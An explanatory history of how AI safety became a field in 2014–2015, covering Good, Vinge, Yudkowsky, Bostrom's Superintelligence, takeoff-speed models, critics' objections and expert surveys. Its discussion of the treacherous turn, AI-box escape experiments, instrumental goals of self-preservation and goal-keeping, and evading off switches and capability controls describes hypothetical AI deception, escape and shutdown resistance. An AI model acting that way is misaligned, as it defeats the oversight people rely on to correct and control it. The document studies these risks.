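# How the debates of 2014 and 2015 about advanced AI and civilisational risk led to the field of AI safety

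## The people, institutions and ideas in place by early 2014

AI safety is research on preventing artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm, including harm to civilisation as a whole. It became a recognised part of AI research around 2014 and 2015. In those two years, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book on machines more intelligent than people, well-known scientists and executives issued public warnings, AI researchers discussed the risks at a conference in Puerto Rico, and Elon Musk paid for the first large round of research grants. OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, began as a non-profit laboratory at the end of 2015, partly because of the same worry.

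By early 2014, people had been arguing in writing for half a century that advanced AI could threaten civilisation. The concern also had the support of three small institutes, a few wealthy donors and a busy web forum. A panel of leading AI researchers had examined it and was mostly unconvinced.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual tasks at about the level of a capable human. No such system existed in 2014, when each program did one narrow kind of task. A superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it, is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Burden (2023) points out in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* that this definition deliberately leaves open how anyone would build one. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A war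 that killed a large part of humanity would not count if the survivors could recover.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. In 2014 people more often spoke of "friendly AI" or "value alignment". Whose values should count is a separate question, and Burden's definition allows for those of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine ability caused by machines improving machines.

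### The argument from Good to Bostrom

The argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a 1965 paper by the British statistician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any human could. That machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

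The step in Good's argument most open to doubt is the one from a better machine to an explosion. It holds only if each generation of machines can make the next improvement roughly as easily as the previous generation made the last one. If the difficulty of improvement grows faster than the ability to improve, progress continues but slows down, without an explosion. In his few sentences, Good did not settle which would happen, and the question came up repeatedly in later disputes.

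Good opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, which did not happen. His guess that the first such machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry now looks more accurate.

Good did take the danger seriously in other writings, and he was not the first. Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2012), collected the early statements in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Good wrote in 1959 that the outcome might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. By 1970 he was arguing that switching off the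 power might not work, because the machine could recommend its own operators, ensure that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He asked for an association to study the matter and hoped for a thorough discussion of the safeguards by 1980.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge developed a part of Good's argument that Good had only touched on. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He used "singularity" for the point beyond which existing models of the future stop working. He counted human extinction among the possible results and judged each of the obvious safeguards inadequate.

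Vinge first considered confining the machine. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. He thought built-in rules would also fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. Laws against the technology, he argued, would only ensure that someone else got it first. The argument from competition rests on familiar facts about firms and states, but the argument about confinement is an analogy that assumes the machine wants to get out.

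Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, set out around 2000 to build a superhuman AI as soon as possible. Over the next three years he concluded that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, and from then on he focused mainly on what its goals should be. In 2004 he proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", the idea that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, to the extent that those wishes agree. Burden reads it as more a design philosophy than a blueprint, and notes that it leaves open how much agreement is enough.

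Yudkowsky also tested Vinge's point about confinement with volunteers. He played an AI confined to a computer and talked with a volunteer who played its gatekeeper. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records three such conversations, two in 2002 and one in 2005, and the gatekeeper let the AI out in all three. Three conversations between humans are weak evidence about superintelligence, but they count slightly against the idea that a clever talker is easy to confine.

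Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, gave the subject its academic form. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the growth of computer hardware and made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) supplied the definition of existential risk that most later writers use. In it, Bostrom argued that people have learned to handle most hazards by trial and error, which cannot work for a disaster that leaves no survivors. He also remarked on how little systematic work anyone had done on existential risks.

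Bostrom placed "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth on his list of ways intelligent life might come to a sudden end, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity might be living. He ranked the list roughly by probability, but cautioned that the order was only a basis for discussion. In his example, a machine is given a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Nobody intends harm, but the designers have mistaken a subgoal for the final goal, and the machine is powerful enough for the mistake to be fatal. By 2014 Bostrom had written a book about superintelligence.

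### Three institutes and the people who paid for them

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who funded it. Its official purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". As his views changed, its purpose shifted from building such a machine to studying how one might go wrong, though Burden finds no clear date for the change.

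In 2005 the institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area, where it found its first prominent backer, the PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. He led a drive in the winter of 2005–06 that matched donations up to $100,000, and then joined the board of advisors. From 2006 the institute ran an annual Singularity Summit, initially at Stanford University, with researchers, entrepreneurs and futurists as speakers. In 2010–11 Edwin Evans and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, together matched donations up to $125,000. The *Timeline of AI safety* names Thiel and Tallinn as the key funders of the early AI safety scene, which it describes as closely tied to transhumanism, the movement to use technology to overcome human biological limits.

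That tie gave the institute an audience but probably made computer scientists less willing to listen to it. Muehlhauser, who became executive director in November 2011, worked to loosen the tie. In November 2012 the institute held its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection, which dealt with how a system can reason reliably under uncertainty. In December it sold the summit to Singularity University. On 30 January 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cut back its public outreach and turned to mathematical research.

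The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom founded at Oxford in November 2005, had a respectability that MIRI lacked. It belonged to the university's philosophy faculty and to what is now the Oxford Martin School. AI was one of its many interests. The staff, who included the futurist Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Toby Ord, also wrote about pandemics, nuclear war, human enhancement and why no one has detected alien civilisations. Between 2008 and 2010 they published 22 journal articles and 34 book chapters. The insurer Amlin helped fund the institute, and in February 2014 the two announced a joint project on the risks that arise when a whole industry relies on similar models.

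The third institute was the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which launched in 2013 according to the *Timeline of AI safety*. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Tallinn founded it. Rees was an unlikely ally, because in his book *Our Final Century* he had put Vinge at or beyond "the visionary fringe" and compared belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture. He evidently still thought that the risks of new technology deserved a research centre. A fourth body, the Future of Life Institute, followed in March 2014.

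Most of the people concerned about AI risk met online. In November 2006 the economist Robin Hanson started *Overcoming Bias*, a blog on errors of reasoning, and Yudkowsky became one of its main writers. In late 2008 the two debated the intelligence explosion there at length, with Hanson doubting that a single AI project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. In February 2009 Yudkowsky opened LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning well where AI risk was a regular topic. The blog became the centre of the rationalist community, and the institute recruited from it.

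Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find how to do the most good with money or time, developed alongside it. FHI shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism, but the movement's charity evaluators were slow to accept the case for working on AI risk. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the evaluator GiveWell, talked with the institute's staff and with Tallinn in 2011. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined one of the calls. In May 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique on LessWrong that questioned whether such speculative work could produce measurable results.

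### What AI researchers had concluded in 2009

AI researchers had already considered the question. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research commissioned a panel on "long-term AI futures" as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society in the United States. He chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The terms of reference that AAAI published covered the nature and timing of possible successes, including the prospect that computers would reach or surpass human-level abilities. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, among them prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng, Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun.

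After some months of discussion by email and telephone, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. The choice was partly symbolic, because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, cautioned that the comparison was limited. The biologists had faced a sudden new power to modify genes and were in the middle of a moratorium, whereas AI had advanced steadily, at a pace its own researchers openly called somewhat disappointing.

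One of the panel's three groups dealt with pace and control. It reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control. It suggested that researchers explain to the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were and return attention to shorter-term problems. The members still saw value in research on understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex systems, "to minimize unexpected outcomes". Some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely its different forms were.

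The other groups discussed nearer-term issues, including privacy, smooth handovers between automated and human control, and machines that can explain their reasoning. They warned that criminals or hostile governments might one day build malware that learns, and asked who is liable when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake.

Panel members presented the highlights at a large AI conference in Pasadena that July, according to the programme of IJCAI (2009). The interim report mentions the "overall comfort" of scientists about the radical scenarios and recommends sharing the reasons for it, but does not give them. It is therefore good evidence of what leading researchers believed in 2009, but much weaker evidence that they were right. Selman, in *Intelligence Explosion*, later recalled a general feeling that the subject required careful study but no urgent action, and that the warnings came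 from outside AI and seemed too alarmist. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced the long-running project of that name back to the panel.

### What had changed in the technology

Five years after the panel, Selman reported that "a good fraction" of AI researchers had changed their minds. The main reason he gave was that machine perception had finally started to work.

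The turning point came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network in the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories, and beat the other entries by a wide margin. A neural network consists of layers of simple units whose connections change during training on examples. The idea was decades old, but Burden explains that hardware had only recently become fast enough to make the networks large and many layers deep, hence the name deep learning. Until about 2010, the computation used to train leading systems had doubled roughly every two years. Burden gives two estimates of the doubling time in the years that followed, 3.4 months and 5.7 months.

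In December 2013 DeepMind, a London company, described a program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen image and the score, without being told the rules. The network had to learn each game from scratch, but its design was the same for all of them. Though a long way from AGI, the program learned for itself how to raise its score, which made it a small working example of the abstract agent Bostrom and Yudkowsky had reasoned about, one that chooses whatever actions best serve its goal. Until then, critics could reply that nobody was building such a thing. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, giving a laboratory whose declared aim was general intelligence the backing of one of the world's richest companies.

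The effort to study the risk was tiny by comparison. In 2011 the Singularity Institute's offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley. A former contractor had embezzled $118,803 from the institute in 2009, almost as much as the maximum that Tallinn and Evans later offered to match. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, at least four of the major donors of 2013 had first come across the institute through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction that Yudkowsky was publishing online chapter by chapter.

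## The arguments of Bostrom's Superintelligence and how they were judged

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), published by Oxford University Press in July 2014, brought these ideas together. Bostrom thought it somewhat likely that superintelligence would be built within the century, though he did not claim that anyone was close. He spent most of the book on what would follow if it were built. He thought people would probably get only one chance, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals would stop them from replacing it or changing those goals. He wrote in the preface that many of his points were probably wrong, but he thought they were better than the prevailing view, which he called the "null hypothesis", that people can safely ignore the prospect of superintelligence for the time being.

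### The chain of claims

The argument starts from the claim that machines can become much more intelligent than people. Bostrom considered several routes to superintelligence, including genetic selection of embryos and whole brain emulation (scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as software), and judged AI the most plausible. The claim depends on the premise that human intelligence is far below any upper limit. Bostrom supported this premise by pointing out that engineers can copy software, edit it, enlarge its memory and run it on faster processors, none of which they can do with a brain.

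A very intelligent machine would still have to become powerful. Bostrom says a project has a decisive strategic advantage when its lead in technology and other resources is large enough for complete world domination. Whether any project would gain one depends largely on how quickly machines improve. If a machine went from human level to far beyond it within days or weeks, the first project would almost certainly finish this transition before the second had begun. Over decades, several projects could make the transition at the same time, with none far enough ahead to dictate to the others. Rivals also copy a leader's ideas, and governments can tax a leader, seize its assets or break it up. A project would therefore gain a decisive advantage only if its machine improved faster than ideas spread between competitors.

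Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that, with some caveats, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A dominant machine's intelligence would therefore not guarantee that its aims were good. The thesis depends on a narrow meaning of intelligence, which Burden reports as roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal *Futures*, gives the example of an agent as intelligent as Einstein whose final goal is to count the blades of grass in a yard for the rest of his life. Such a goal would be very odd in a human being, but it involves no contradiction. The thesis is only a claim that such a machine could exist, and it includes no estimate of how often engineers trying to make something useful would end up with one.

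Odd goals become dangerous because of what Bostrom called instrumental convergence. He argued that agents with very different final goals would share several instrumental goals, which they would pursue because they help with something else. These are to stay in existence, keep their present goals, reason better, improve their technology and acquire resources. For example, a machine cannot finish any task if someone has switched it off. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had made much the same argument in 2008. Both versions assume a machine that pursues its goal consistently and picks the actions that serve it best. Burden points out that people, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously behave like this, and leaves open whether a superintelligence would.

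Bostrom's best-known example combines the two theses. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory, and resists interference because interference would mean fewer paperclips. Asking for exactly one million paperclips does not help much, because the machine can never be certain that it has counted correctly and keeps taking resources to count again. Bostrom calls it "perverse instantiation" when an outcome meets the letter of an instruction but defeats its purpose. Brundage repeats an example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, in which a machine told to keep people safe and happy seals them all in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

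Bostrom argues that a machine could behave well in tests and still turn against its operators later, which he calls the "treacherous turn". While a machine is weak, its operators can shut it down or alter it, so a machine with harmful goals has good reason to cooperate. Once nobody can stop it, that reason disappears and it may stop behaving well. This requires a machine that understands its own situation, plans well ahead and has goals that extend beyond the test. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that such a machine is safe, because a safe machine and a treacherous one behave alike. For the same reason, nobody can refute Bostrom's claim simply by watching a machine behave well.

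The control problem is Bostrom's name for the question of how to keep a superintelligence from acting against its makers' interests. He sorted the possible answers into two families. The first, capability control, limits what the machine can do. Its makers might box it in, so that it can affect the world only through a narrow channel, or stunt it by restricting its intellect or its information. They might also give it incentives to cooperate, or set tripwires that shut it down at signs of dangerous activity.

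Motivation selection means shaping the machine's goals. The makers might write its rules or goals directly, give it goals of limited scope, or enhance a mind that already has acceptable motives. They might also specify a procedure for the machine to determine its values, as Yudkowsky had proposed with coherent extrapolated volition. Bostrom regarded capability control as a stopgap, since it protects people only while the machine stays confined. He thought someone would eventually have to solve the problem of motivation.

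### How fast a takeoff would be

The step from human level to superintelligence was among the most disputed in the book. Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes, hours or days. He thought a fast or moderate one more likely, though he did not exclude a slow one. He expressed the speed as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance, or dI/dt = O/R

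Here I is the system's intelligence and t is time. Optimisation power, O, is the skilled effort put into improving the system. Recalcitrance, R, is the system's resistance to improvement, so a high R means a given effort achieves little. The effort comes from the project building the system, the rest of the world and the system itself. At first people supply nearly all of it. At what Bostrom called the crossover, the system begins to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else combined. After that, each gain in ability also adds to the effort behind the next gain.

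An example shows how much then depends on R. Suppose that I starts at 1, t is measured in years, and all the effort comes from the system itself, so that O = I. R starts at 10 in each row of the table, so all three systems begin by improving at 0.1 a year.

| Recalcitrance | Equation | Solution | I after 1 year | I after 5 years | I after 9 years | I after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
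| Constant: R = 10 | dI/dt = I/10 | I = e^(t/10) | 1.11 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.72 |
| Falling: R = 10/I | dI/dt = I²/10 | I = 10/(10 − t) | 1.11 | 2 | 10 | no finite value |
| Rising: R = 10·I | dI/dt = 1/10 | I = 1 + t/10 | 1.10 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 |

With constant recalcitrance, intelligence grows exponentially and reaches about 2.7 after ten years. If improvement gets easier as the system gets better, intelligence passes 100 shortly after 9.9 years and grows without bound as year ten approaches. If improvement gets harder in proportion to intelligence, it reaches only 2 after ten years. After one year the three cases are almost impossible to tell apart, so early measurements would be little help in identifying which one was happening.

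The size of R matters as well as its direction. If constant recalcitrance were 0.01 instead of 10, the system would double in intelligence every two and a half days. Even with recalcitrance rising as 0.01·I, it would reach 101 within a year. The formula is a good way to organise the disagreement, but settling it would require measuring intelligence, effort and recalcitrance to find out which equation applies. Benthall (2017) rightly complains in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that Bostrom supplied no units for any of them.

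Bostrom's example uses falling recalcitrance. He supposed that a roughly constant effort had been doubling a system's capacity every 18 months, about the historical pace of computer hardware together with advances in software. This implies that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to capacity. If it kept falling this way after the crossover, the next doubling would take 7.5 months. The system would be a thousand times more capable after 17.9 months, and the formula would give infinity at 18. Bostrom said that physical limits would take effect before then and that he meant the calculation only as an illustration. The result also depends heavily on the assumption of constant effort. If effort had been growing along with capacity, the same doublings would imply constant recalcitrance, and capacity would grow only exponentially after the crossover.

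Bostrom had more concrete reasons to expect low recalcitrance around the human level. The owners of a human-level program could run more copies of it as soon as they bought more computers. The program could also learn quickly from what people had already written. He imagined a machine that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old, but fast enough to master the Library of Congress within a few weeks.

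Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on the book, set out the argument for a fast takeoff in ten steps, supplying several that the chapter left unstated. She concluded that the argument did not hold. Below her post, a commenter asked why a machine that could read so fast would not have read most of the internet before reaching human level. The development of language models has since supported this objection. As Burden describes them, these models train on a very large body of text before anyone adapts them to particular tasks, so they draw on that text long before they match people in general ability.

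Grace's main doubt concerned the crossover, and she used Google to illustrate it. Suppose Google makes searching 10% faster and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches. They save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvements arrive 1.0005 times as fast. The feedback is tiny because very little of what Google produces goes back into its own work. To reach the crossover, an AI project would have to produce more of what it needs than the rest of the world produces for it. The chapter did not indicate how far away that point was.

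She also looked for evidence that money speeds up a technology, since Bostrom expected investment to rise sharply once a machine reached human level. Her one example was renewable energy, where she saw surprisingly little relation between public funding and progress. Brundage cites this as a reason to doubt that funding speeds up technology in general, but one example is weak support for such a broad doubt.

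Benthall raised the familiar doubt about Good's argument, that recalcitrance might rise and leave only the linear growth in the last row of the table. He thought this plausible because a system would make the easy improvements first and then have to search harder for the rest. He wrongly said that Bostrom never mentioned the possibility. Bostrom claimed that a takeoff could be fast even if recalcitrance rose moderately, if effort grew quickly enough. Linear growth also doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, because the rate of growth could be very high.

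Benthall also tried to estimate recalcitrance for one ability, prediction. A reasoner that updates its beliefs from evidence by the rules of probability can improve by calculating more accurately or faster, starting from better assumptions, or getting better data. Accuracy cannot improve once the calculation is exact, hardware limits speed, and the reasoner has no intelligent way to choose better starting assumptions without evidence. To improve further, it must get faster computers and new data from outside. This is a sound argument against a program that becomes superintelligent by rewriting its own code in isolation. It is weaker against a machine that can buy computers and run experiments, and it does not show how far above human ability the limits lie. Benthall did not think his argument decisive.

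Hanson still saw no plausible way for a single project to pull far ahead. In a passage Brundage quotes, he describes intelligence as a name for being good at many mental tasks by using many separate modules, so there is no one place to improve it. Brundage also quotes the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suspected that AI research might one day hit a wall because the problems become exponentially more complex. Such a wall might explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite their larger brains. In the formula, it would mean that R rises steeply. Bengio added that nobody knew enough to make more than an informed guess.

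More recent mathematics suggests that growth towards infinity is harder to achieve than the formula implies. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) starts from the equation dA/dt = k·A^r, where A is the capability of AI systems. The table's constant, falling and rising recalcitrance correspond to r = 1, r = 2 and r = 0, and any r above 1 sends A to infinity at a definite date. The paper then accounts for the time between one AI system and the better system it helps to build. If that time cannot fall below some minimum, A stays finite at every date, however large each improvement is, though it can still grow faster than exponentially. The unbounded curve in Bostrom's example is therefore a poor guide to the end of the process, but it may describe an earlier stretch quite well.

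### Davis's objections and the reply from MIRI

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Ernest Davis (2014), a computer scientist at New York University, criticised more than Bostrom's claims about the speed of the takeoff. He called the opening chapters the best survey of their material he had seen, but thought the rest of the book had serious flaws, beginning with its treatment of intelligence as a single quantity that can grow almost indefinitely. Davis wrote that Bostrom would call this a simplification, but that the case for a rapid takeoff is much weaker without it.

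Davis was particularly doubtful about a conclusion that Bostrom drew from a comparison of Yudkowsky's. On a scale of intelligence that includes mice, the difference between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny, so Bostrom inferred that a machine would need much less time to cross that gap than to reach the village idiot's level. Davis accepted the comparison but argued that the last stretch might be harder to engineer, because scientists know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the abilities that everyone shares. He also thought extra speed would help less than Bostrom supposed, because a slower machine can do anything a faster one can if people are willing to wait.

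Davis also doubted that more intelligence always brings more power. Brains grew a great deal during evolution before humans appeared, yet no animal gained control of the planet. Bostrom expected the relation between a superintelligence and people to be like that between people and mice. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like that between an elephant and a mouse.

In February 2015 MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky had founded, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. It objected that Davis had overstated several of Bostrom's claims. Bostrom never said that intelligence could be infinite or make a machine omnipotent, and he offered the equations as a toy model. A machine would not need unlimited power to overcome humanity, just as people did not need it to gain a decisive advantage over chimpanzees. MIRI also argued that greater speed would be an enormous advantage,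 since a group of artificial scientists who thought a million times faster than human ones would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 250,000 years in three months.

The arithmetic is right, but it covers only the thinking. MIRI conceded that a discovery might require a giant particle accelerator, in which case everyone would have to wait for it to be built. Neither side had evidence on how much of science and engineering is limited in this way. MIRI also divided the case for an explosion into five questions, such as whether improvements in programming ability would speed up further improvements and whether they would also improve other abilities, but gave no data to answer any of them. Davis's criticism is therefore much weaker as an objection to the book's logic, but it keeps most of its force against any confidence that a takeoff would be fast.

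Davis disagreed with Bostrom more sharply on ethics. He believed that understanding human morality as people now practise it was one of the easier problems in AI. If a machine could manipulate people, as Bostrom expected, it would need to know what they consider right and wrong. Davis saw no great technical difficulty in then getting it to comply. He proposed that the designers choose a set of admirable people who were already dead, so that the machine could not alter their preferences, and tell it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. He meant this only as a minimum standard, enough to prevent extermination or enslavement.

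MIRI replied that a machine could understand morality without becoming moral, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. Davis's proposal also has a timing problem. Before a highly intelligent machine exists, programmers would have to define "admirable person" and "disapprove" in code, which they do not know how to do. Once it exists, they could ask it to work out the definitions, but only if they already had reason to trust its answers. The timing argument is the stronger of the two, provided that the machine can become dangerous before anyone has tied its goals to what it understands. If it comes to understand people early, while it is still weak, Davis's approach looks much more practical.

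Davis thought an off switch would be easy to provide. The makers could hide a device inside the machine that cuts the power, or sets off a small grenade, when it receives a signal. A hidden switch might well work against a machine of modest ability, but it is less reassuring against one that can guess the switch exists and persuade or deceive the people who control the signal. Researchers at MIRI were already formulating this problem mathematically.

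Davis was more amused by one of Bostrom's incentive methods, which relies on the machine suspecting that it lives in a simulation whose creators might punish it for bad behaviour. He saw this as the old belief in a God who punishes sin, restated for modern philosophers. He noted that the old objection also applies, since even if such a creator exists, there is little reason to be sure that he rewards virtue.

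### What experts expected

To estimate when human-level machines might arrive, Bostrom drew on a survey he had carried out with the philosopher Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives the full results. Müller and Bostrom asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They sent the questionnaire to four groups: participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two Oxford conferences on AGI, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI.

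| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Median chance of superintelligence within 2 years after that level | The same within 30 years | Mean chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% | 35% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% | 36% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% | 19% |
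| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% | 75% | 31% |

Across all the groups, the median respondent gave a 10% chance of such a machine by 2022 and a 90% chance by 2075, assuming that science would continue without major disruption. For the last column, respondents assumed that the machine would exist at some point and divided 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to existential catastrophe. They gave catastrophe itself 18% on average.

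The combined figures need care because only 31% of those approached replied, and more than two-fifths of the replies came from the AGI conferences, whose participants had already committed themselves to the goal of general AI. That group pulled the overall median down to 2040, while the other groups' medians fell between 2048 and 2050. The most-cited authors, who come closest to a sample of leading researchers, put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 8%, compared with 24% in the AGI group. Anyone who belonged to two groups was counted twice. The medians also exclude "never" answers, which made up 16.5% of responses to the question about a 90% chance.

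The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, declined to answer the questionnaire and told the organisers that it was biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom suspected that others who thought the whole idea confused had also stayed silent, so they pressed 28 non-respondents to reply. Three did, and their answers gave no sign that the missing respondents expected later dates, though three answers are too few to show much.

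An earlier poll shows how much the results depend on who is asked and how the questions are worded. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 41% of those who voted said that machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. Respondents to Bostrom's survey mostly agreed with him that the subject was serious, but they did not think a fast takeoff was likely. The median respondent saw only a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of human-level machines, and among the most-cited authors the figure was 5%.

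Surveys of this kind have continued. As of 2026, the median forecast is 2042 in the surveys by AI Impacts, a research group that polls published machine-learning researchers, and 2050 in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of experts that spring. AI Impacts asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, again assuming that science continues without major disruption. The institute asked when a system would outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its median of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Both definitions are stricter than Müller and Bostrom's "most human professions", so the three medians do not form a trend.

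### What the book added to earlier writing

Few of the main ideas in *Superintelligence* were new in 2014. Good and Omohundro had contributed some of them, and Bostrom had published the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses in 2012. Burden therefore treats the book as the culmination of a period in which writers had worked out most of these ideas. Before the book came out, a newcomer had to piece the case together from conference papers, edited volumes, journalistic books and a great many blog posts. Brundage, who knew that literature, found the book clearer, more rigorous and more complete than anything before it.

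Having the argument in a single volume from a university press made it much easier to examine. Davis could attack a particular inference, Grace could count the unstated steps in a chapter, and MIRI could cite page numbers in reply. The book also gave both sides terms such as "control problem", "treacherous turn" and "decisive strategic advantage", which let people argue about one step without going over the others. But a memorable name can make a conjecture sound like an established result, and a short summary could easily lose Bostrom's many qualifications.

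Brundage thought the book refuted the null hypothesis that the risks of superintelligence could be ignored. He noted that many newspaper articles tried to rebut the book by pointing to the limits of existing AI, which missed its argument. The argument was that the control problem might take decades to solve, so research could be worth starting early even if superintelligent machines were also decades away. This doesn't depend on a fast takeoff or a high probability of disaster, so it survived most of the objections to the book.

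Brundage was less impressed by the practical advice. Bostrom recommended that society slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, and that people develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. Brundage found the first principle hard to disagree with but of little use without an account of which technologies to slow and how. He had similar doubts about the second, since calls to build shared values into technology were already common. Davis, despite his scepticism, had no objection to rules that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence, though he did not expect them to affect real work in the foreseeable future. He rejected Bostrom's assumption that superintelligence was coming and that people could only try to make it good.

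Musk and Bill Gates recommended the book, which helped it reach readers that academic reviews would not have reached. Musk already knew the subject, and Bostrom thanks him in the acknowledgements for extensive discussions, along with Tallinn, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark, and Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of DeepMind.

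## The public warnings and the objections of AI researchers

Most people who heard about superintelligence in 2014 and 2015 heard about it from someone more famous than Bostrom. Within a year, the physicist Stephen Hawking, Musk, Gates and the investor Sam Altman warned publicly about where AI might lead. None of the four did AI research, and several AI researchers called the warnings premature or confused in interviews and essays.

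### The warnings, from Hawking to Altman

The Hollywood film *Transcendence*, in which Johnny Depp plays a scientist who becomes a superintelligent machine, prompted the first warning. On 19 April 2014 the Huffington Post published *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines*, which Hawking wrote with Tegmark, Russell and the physicist Frank Wilczek. They thought that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be a mistake, potentially the worst ever. They argued that no law of physics prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does. Such a machine might repeatedly redesign itself, as Good had suggested, and surpass people at finance, research, political manipulation and weapons design. They wrote that the effects of AI would depend in the short term on who controlled it, and in the long term on whether it could be controlled at all.

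All this supports the claim that superintelligence is possible, but Hawking and his co-authors gave no probability for it. To convey how unprepared people were, they compared its arrival to that of an alien civilisation that had sent a message saying it would come in a few decades. Nobody, they argued, would respond simply by promising to leave the lights on. The comparison assumes that AI is coming on a timetable, as the aliens are, and most critics disputed that assumption.

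The article drew attention because of Hawking's fame. *The Independent* reprinted it on 1 May with his name in the headline, although Russell was the only one of the four co-authors who worked on AI. Muehlhauser (2015), in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, also credits Russell with the analogy to aliens. The co-authors complained that little serious research was done outside four non-profit institutes. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell were advisers to one of these, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, as Moss (2014) announced on the website of Cambridge's philosophy faculty. Tegmark had also just co-founded another, the Future of Life Institute. *The Independent*'s author notes did not mention these ties, so the article looked more like an outside endorsement than it was.

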